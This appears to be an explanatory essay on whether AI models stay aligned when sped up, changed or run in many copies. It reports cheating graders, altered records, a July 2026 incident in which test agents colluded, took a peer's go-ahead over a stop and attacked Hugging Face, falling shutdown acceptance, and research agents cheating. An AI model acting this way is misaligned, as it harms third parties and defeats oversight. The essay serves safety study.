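Without a written goal, people have to judge a new model by its behaviour, and they can observe very little of it. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of 20 tokens. Most are nonsense, but even a trillion tests would cover only a tiny share of the sensible ones. A new model isn't meant to be equivalent to anything, so no equivalence proof can cover the untested sequences, and its developers have to hope that untested situations resemble the tested ones.

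As with quantisation, average scores can hide the differences that matter most. Turchin describes two AIs with about the same average. One solves ten out of ten tasks of difficulty 100, while the other solves nine out of ten tasks of difficulty 110 and fails badly at the tenth. The second might be the better researcher but would be a much worse driver. A new architecture that raises the average could turn the first kind of system into the second.

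Salib gives three reasons to expect goal misgeneralisation whenever training rewards an AI for results. First, many other goals correlate with the intended one in training, so an AI is likely to earn its first rewards by pursuing one of those, and later training may build on it. Second, concrete goals are easier to plan around. A person deciding what to do in the morning can work out how to get food, but can hardly work out how to increase the number of their distant descendants. Third, developers discard systems they catch pursuing the reward itself, for instance by tampering with the scoring, and this favours systems that have learned to pursue something else.

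A model trained from scratch goes through all of this again, while one retrained from the old weights starts with the old goals and may keep most of them. Nobody can predict how much training it would take to change those goals.

Narrow training can have broad effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. A company that tested the model only on programming would have missed this change.

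Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network is doing from its internal calculations. If they could reliably identify a model's goals this way, developers could check a new model directly. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it predicted the automatic scoring systems used in training would rate highly, even when users would not like it. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed.

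The experiment shows that inspection can reveal things that conversation doesn't. But the teams knew there was something to find, and the training data gave them clues they might not have found in the weights alone. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at particular answers, but the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tried. Even a complete account of one answer would not show what the model would pursue in a different situation.

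A change of architecture also sets back inspectors, because many of their tools are trained on the internal activity of one particular network. If that network is only lightly retrained, some of what the tools learned may still apply, but with a new design inspectors have to start much of the work again.

### Pruning, distillation and training for speed

Engineers often make a model faster by methods that fall between an exact speed-up and a new model. They can still check the faster model against the old one, but the two won't fully match.

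Pruning removes weights or whole neurons that seem to contribute little. If a neuron's output is zero for every possible input, removing it changes nothing, and engineers may be able to prove this. More often, they know only that the neuron did little on sample texts. A neuron that responds only to requests for nerve agents would look useless on a sample of questions about batteries, and removing it could weaken the model's refusals. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker et al., 2019) found that pruned image classifiers kept nearly the same average accuracy but did much worse on a small set of unusual images. Engineers also usually retrain a pruned model to recover lost accuracy, which changes the remaining weights.

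In distillation, a company trains a smaller, faster model, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Engineers can measure how closely the two agree on any text they choose. But the student is too small to match the teacher everywhere, and on texts unlike its training examples, it relies on whatever general rule it has learned. If every convincing explanation the teacher gave in those examples was also true, the student could have learned to produce explanations that are true or ones that are merely convincing.

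A student model can also inherit traits that nobody can see in the training texts. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a copy of GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and then had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained another copy of the same model on the lists. When they asked that copy for its favourite animal, it chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training.

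Cloud and colleagues repeated the experiment with a teacher that earlier training had made misaligned. They filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions. The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. The researchers also proved that, under certain conditions, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights closer to the teacher.

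The traits a student model inherits therefore depend on its starting weights as well as its training texts. A company that distils a large model into a much smaller one usually can't start the student from the teacher's weights, so the student should inherit mainly what the texts show. It may lose safeguards and hidden flaws that don't appear in them. If the student does start from the same weights as the teacher, removing suspicious texts is not enough to keep the teacher's flaws out.

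A company can also retrain a model to reach its answers in fewer steps, for example by rewarding correct explanations of fewer than 2,000 tokens. Engineers can compare the final answers, which are supposed to stay the same, but they can't compare the reasoning step by step, because the training is meant to change it. The model might learn to leave out repetition or to skip the check that used to catch a dangerous mistake. Overseers would also have less reasoning to read.

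### New designs that are easier to check

Some changes of architecture are as easy to verify as a speed-up. In *Net2Net* (2015), Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens showed how to enlarge a network without changing its outputs. Suppose a neuron produces the value 6 and the next layer multiplies it by 0.5, which gives 3. The engineers add a second neuron with the same incoming weights, so it also produces 6, and halve both outgoing weights to 0.25:

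6 × 0.25 + 6 × 0.25 = 3

The two neurons always receive the same inputs and produce the same value, so the sum equals the old result. Engineers can also add a whole layer that passes its inputs on unchanged. Either way, the network has a new architecture, but apart from rounding errors it computes what the old one did.

The enlarged network is no more capable than the old one until someone trains it further, and the guarantee ends when that training begins. But the method separates enlargement from training, so if a new fault appears, engineers know it came from the training. If they save a copy after every stage, they can look for the stage where the fault first appeared.

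How hard a change is to check depends on whether the new version is supposed to compute the same thing as the old one, not on whether the architecture changed. For example, adding a duplicate neuron changes the architecture without affecting the answers. Storing weights with fewer digits can change the answers even though the architecture stays the same.

A new design could be safer to adopt than an exact copy of the old one if people could understand it better. If they don't understand the original, proving that a faster model matches it leaves them with the same unknowns. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. The parts of the network that handled simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation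 mark, were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar ability. In some cases the researchers could follow the whole calculation.

These were small models doing simple tasks, and working out how a model closes a quotation is much simpler than working out its goals. They also needed far more computing power to train and run than ordinary models of the same ability. With current methods, a company that chose such a design to understand its model could run far fewer copies on the same hardware.

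## Whether an unchanged model stays safe at greater speed and in greater numbers

An unchanged model is as likely as before to give any particular response to a given input. But a million copies will receive inputs that one copy never did, including messages from each other, and their supervisors will have less time to check each copy's work.

Some failures may be new alignment problems, while others may be existing flaws made larger. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether enough tests of a single copy, working alone, would have revealed the fault. If so, the model already had it.

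### Rare failures

Take again the model that bypasses a security restriction once in a million tasks. If the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n tasks is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^n

| Tasks a day | Chance of at least one failure that day |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

A company that runs 1,000 tasks a day has an even chance of seeing no failure for almost two years.

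However, the tasks given to copies are often not independent. If the failure comes from an unlucky draw of tokens, failures will be scattered among the copies. But if a particular wording triggers it, and the company put that wording in the instructions for all its copies, they could all fail on the same day. The long-run average failure rate could be the same in both cases, but people can contain scattered failures much more easily.

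Ordinary tests are too small to show that a million copies would be safe, but developers may be able to forecast rare failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, did this by measuring how close a model came to failing. A single answer shows only whether the model failed that time. The researchers instead estimated the probability that each request would produce a forbidden answer, either by sampling many answers or by calculating it from the model's token probabilities. As the number of requests grew, the probability for the riskiest one followed a regular pattern:

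−log p = C × n^(−k)

Here p is the highest failure probability expected among n requests. The researchers found C and k from the ten riskiest requests in a small test.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a 1 in 100,000,000 chance of producing a forbidden answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. The number of zeros in the odds has fallen by a quarter, from eight to six. Under the formula, it falls by a quarter each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

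| Requests | Failure probability of the riskiest request |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million | 1 in 340 |

No request in a test of 1,000 would have looked dangerous, but a million requests would probably include one that made the model fail about once in 340 tries. The average failure rate from the small test would therefore be too low, because the test would miss the requests that cause most of the failures.

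The researchers tested their forecasts against much larger sets of requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, 34% of forecasts underestimated the risk, which is a more dangerous error than overestimating it.

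Jones and colleagues also wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that turn a model into, for example, a sales or medical assistant. They then used multiple-choice questions to test whether the model would seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. When no instructions in a small test made the model prefer the bad answer, they forecast how often such instructions would turn up in a larger set. These forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 11, roughly the difference between one incident a year and one every five weeks. That leaves a lot of uncertainty, but without a forecast a developer would know only that the small test had found no such instructions.

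The method has been checked only for deployments up to a thousand times the size of the test. A million copies each doing 100 tasks a day would handle 100 million in total. A developer who had tested a million requests would have to extrapolate by a factor of 100 for the first day and more than 30,000 for the first year. The forecasts also assume that later requests resemble those in the test, so tests based on customers' questions are poor evidence about copies that mostly design experiments or read one another's notes.

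Where the tasks do stay the same, running a model faster or in more copies makes its existing rare failures happen more often. A single copy would eventually show them too, though it might take decades.

### More time to reason

Faster chips alone don't change how the chemist's model reasons, but its behaviour can change if the chemist uses the time saved to let it reason for longer.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which models performed worse when they reasoned for longer. They varied the length by asking the model for a certain amount of reasoning. They also ran tests without specifying an amount, collecting five answers to each question and comparing those with shorter reasoning to those with longer reasoning.

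In one test, models had to say how many fruits a person with an apple and an orange has, in a question that also included irrelevant probabilities or computer code. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer about the probabilities. When DeepSeek R1 chose how long to reason and the question contained five distractions, its accuracy fell from 70% to 30%.

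Another task was to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. With more reasoning, Opus 4 relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Giving the model a few examples of students with known grades largely corrected this. Longer reasoning did not cause this problem on standard arithmetic tests, so the effect depends on the task.

The researchers then tried 15 sets of questions about safety. In one set, the model says whether it is willing to be turned off. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3 and stayed at about 71% for DeepSeek R1. Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any wish to continue. After long reasoning, it often described a reluctance to stop, but it also often questioned whether the reluctance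 was real.

The experiment shows that a safety score measured at one reasoning length may not hold at another, even though the weights are the same. It doesn't show that more reasoning generally makes models less safe. Gema and colleagues chose the questions about being turned off because they showed the clearest trend, and most of the other safety results were flat or noisy. A multiple-choice answer about being turned off is also weak evidence of how a model would act if someone tried to turn it off.

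Longer reasoning may also make a model's errors less consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose the chemist repeatedly asks the model what temperature an electrolyte breaks down at, and the right answer is 60 °C. The model's answers average 64 °C, with a standard deviation of 6 °C. Bias contributes 4² = 16 to the average squared error, and variance contributes 6² = 36, or about 69% of the total.

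The researchers asked models each question at least 30 times, on tests of scientific knowledge, programming and safety. Inconsistency made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Hard questions lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. Answers with longer-than-median reasoning were much less consistent than those with shorter reasoning, though about equally accurate.

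That still doesn't prove that length causes inconsistency, because a model may reason longer when an attempt is already going badly. Giving the models a larger reasoning budget is a better test of the effect of extra computing power. The larger budget improved their accuracy and made the errors of every model except Sonnet 4 slightly more consistent.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Extra copies can help with such errors. When the researchers averaged several answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but the bias stayed the same. If the chemist averaged nine answers, the variance would fall from 36 to 4 and the total error from 52 to 20. The remaining 16 comes from bias, which no number of copies would reduce. A preference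 for convincing explanations over true ones is also a bias, so averaging would not remove it. Averaging also can't undo an action that one copy has already taken.

More reasoning can also make a model safer. Jones and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues and by Zaremba and colleagues in which more computing at inference made models harder to jailbreak, or trick into breaking their rules. A model with time to reason may recognise a dangerous request disguised as fiction that it might miss if it answered at once.

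Together, the results give no general reason to expect a model to become less safe when it has longer to think, but they do support testing it at the reasoning lengths developers intend to use. Developers can run these tests on one copy, so harmful effects of long reasoning are better described as flaws that short tests missed than as a new alignment problem.

### What happened when agents found one another

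The best evidence about large groups comes from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI had meant to test in isolation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but only a fraction used an improvised message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over five days. About 700 of them joined the attack.

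METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the safety group Redwood Research investigated and found that many of the agents had been given tasks that mistakes in the test made impossible. These agents looked for a way to get a passing score anyway, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked. They also tried to alter their records, wrongly believing the scorer would check them. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary with the same title that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

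The number of agents mattered in at least three ways. First, a larger group is more likely to include an agent that does something unusual. Suppose one agent in a thousand would set up an unapproved message board, and one in ten would use a board it came across. A group of ten would probably never have a board. In a group of 10,000, about ten agents would set one up and about a thousand would join. The weights determine both tendencies, but testing agents in isolation would reveal only the tendency to set up a board, since there would be no board to join.

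Second, the agents pooled their work. They divided projects among themselves, and one agent gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Agents with the same task teamed up with what they called their exact duplicates. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. METR concluded that the group reached milestones no agent could have reached alone.

Third, agents influenced one another's judgement. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that stopped because it recognised that the next step would do unauthorised harm. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued. OpenAI lists adopting other agents' goals as one of four kinds of misalignment behind the incident. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting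 passwords and access for the group.

The other three kinds were cheating to get a higher score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, and communicating without permission. Training had made some of this worse before the July tests. OpenAI re-examined a training run that contributed to the main model involved and found that complex cheating had become more common during the run and that the training had then reinforced it. Unauthorised communication had also increased. OpenAI believes this began when the model carried over habits from tasks where agents were meant to work together.

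The choice of model also seems to have mattered. An internal research model was responsible for most of the activity, while Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model in the same tests, accounted for roughly 5%. It's impossible to tell how much more likely the internal model was to join in without knowing how many agents ran each model.

Two features of the tests also increased the risk. The tests included 198 tasks, 22% of the 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents mainly responsible also used an extremely large amount of reasoning, and OpenAI reports that some tried riskier strategies as they used more. Long reasoning may have made their behaviour less safe, but impossible tasks could explain both, because an agent stuck on one reasons for longer and has a stronger incentive to cheat.

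OpenAI later measured how often a model would try to compromise its infrastructure on these tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and supporting software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT. The same model, with unchanged weights, can therefore be much safer in one setting than in another. But if failures grew in proportion to the number of agents, running a hundred times as many agents would cancel a hundredfold improvement.

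The incident is also evidence about whether copies of one model will behave alike. The agents cooperated more than one would expect from Salib's worry about rival copies. But they also duplicated one another's work, and one group blocked another's work and ignored that group's requests to pause. Some agents read the messages, described the attack as unethical and refused to take part. A few tried to stop others from transferring private data.

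Copies can diverge like this because they sample different tokens and then read different messages. This provides some protection, since one copy may object to what another proposes. But in July the objectors did not stop the attack, and no agent is known to have alerted a person. The roughly 500 agents that used the message board without joining the attack can't all be counted as objectors, because some had probably finished before it began.

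A controlled experiment would run the same model on the same tasks in groups of ten, a thousand and ten thousand, with and without a way to communicate. In the July incident, the agents had different tasks, budgets and starting times, and some ran different models. The experiments by Kim, Li and their colleagues varied how agents worked together, but they measured how well teams performed, not whether their members kept to their rules. It is therefore impossible to say how much smaller the incident would have been with a tenth as many agents.

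Of the ways that running more copies of a model could make it less safe, agents accepting goals from one another has the best claim to be a new alignment problem. An agent's willingness to do this has no effect while it works alone. Developers can test for it by showing one copy invented messages from others, and OpenAI is building training tasks that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions. But thousands of agents working for days may write messages that testers did not anticipate.

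### Review at human speed

If agents work 50 times as fast as people, they can do 50 days of human work in the day a person takes to review a change. If the change contains a mistake, all of that work may depend on it by the time the reviewer finds it.

The company could make the agents wait for approval. Suppose a step takes a person 50 hours and an agent one hour, and approval takes another 24 hours in either case. The person then needs 74 hours and the agent 25, so the agent is only about three times as fast. Removing the approval would restore the full fiftyfold gain. The faster the agents are, the more speed the company loses by keeping people in the process.

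Software companies already face a mild form of this choice. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose technology chief told its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI.

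The company reached its target after ten months, by which time AI had written about 90% of the pull requests. The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. A growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment.

Despite this, the company did not have to undo or repair accepted changes any more often. That is good evidence against a sudden rise in obvious faults, but weaker evidence about hidden ones, because developers can undo only the changes they know to be bad. The evidence also comes from a single company with unusually generous access to AI tools, where developers chose when to start using them. Even so, doubling output was enough for AI to take over much of the checking.

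Other research suggests that the pressure on reviewers is widespread. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. If that held everywhere, using AI to double the number of changes would create about 2.2 times as much reviewing. The paper also cites evidence that many AI-written pull requests get no review.

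*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that developers valued AI review for its quality and speed, but those who used it did not report less difficulty keeping up. The study also quotes instructions that the software company StrongDM gives its agents, which forbid people to review the code.

The Hugging Face incident shows that people can take a long time to notice a problem without suitable monitoring. An agent first left a message for other agents during a training run on May 12. An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages later that month, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't realise what the messages meant. The main attack began on July 11. A security alert led to an investigation on July 19, and OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

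Finding out what had happened was also slow. Three investigators from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, mostly studying one week of activity. They had about 1,300 very long records to examine and relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing on the analysis. Some of the activity under investigation was missing from the data.

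Slow review gives a model's existing flaws more time to do harm, though it doesn't change what the model pursues. However, it can lead to worse alignment in later models. OpenAI's training run, for example, kept rewarding cheating that nobody had noticed.

### Copying the monitors and the researchers

People don't have to do all the checking themselves, because a company that can run a million fast agents can also run fast monitors to watch them. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning, but had not switched them on for the July tests. It later found that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face.

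OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In that time, an agent working at 50 times human speed could do 25 hours of human work. OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to shut agents down automatically.

Running more copies of a monitor reduces the mistakes it makes by chance, but not the mistakes that every copy makes. Suppose a monitor always misses 5% of dangerous actions and misses 10% of the rest by chance. One copy would miss 14.5% of dangerous actions. Three copies checking independently would miss 5.1%, and a thousand would still miss 5%. To get below 5%, the company would need a monitor with different blind spots, such as one based on another model or on fixed rules.

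Companies can also run many copies of AI agents that do alignment research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for ways to correct ten known faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, sharing their results. An agent would propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour and receive a score based on several public tests. The score was zero unless the model improved on every test, and the researchers rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at general tasks.

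For all ten faults, the agents' top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains persisted when the researchers applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times as large. In an early trial on a much more capable system, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent trained an unfinished version of Opus 4.8 using about 2,400 examples. The trained model scored close to the released version on the ten faults, though these faults cover only part of alignment.

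The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours to develop each one. These ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and a person cost $150. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, not counting the chips that trained the models, while a person's eight hours would cost $1,200.

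This comparison favours the agents. They could learn from each result and try again, while the people could not. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 noisy measurements, so it probably includes some luck. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence that agents can find many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct contest.

Faster chips for the agents would have given only a limited speedup, because every attempt included half an hour of training. More copies could try more methods at once, if the company also had chips to train the models. A hardware overhang could benefit this kind of safety research.

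But copies of an AI researcher also have its flaws. The researchers monitored 1,601 of the agents' runs and found cheating in 2.4% of them (about 38). Some agents resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by luck, and others hid a step that broke the rules.

The system that approved each method was also Opus 4.8, so it may have shared some of the agents' blind spots. The final test was more secure because the operating system prevented the agents from accessing its data. That protection didn't depend on any model's judgement and would work equally well with thousands of agents.

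Chen and colleagues chose faults that public tests can measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers research where no such test exists and people have to judge whether an argument is sound. Even without trying to sabotage the work, AIs doing this research may make systematic errors that neither they nor people notice. The company would then be confident that its next model was aligned when it wasn't. That is worse than finding no solution, because a company that knows it has failed can still decide to wait.

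More copies could make this worse by producing convincing research faster than people could find the errors in it. They could also search for those errors, and might find many that a single copy would overlook. How much this helps depends on whether the copies' errors are random or shared, and people currently have no reliable way to tell for research they can't check themselves. A company that wanted to use its spare chips for safety could start with faults it can already measure, and have some copies develop tests for the others. People would still need time to decide whether those tests measured the right thing.
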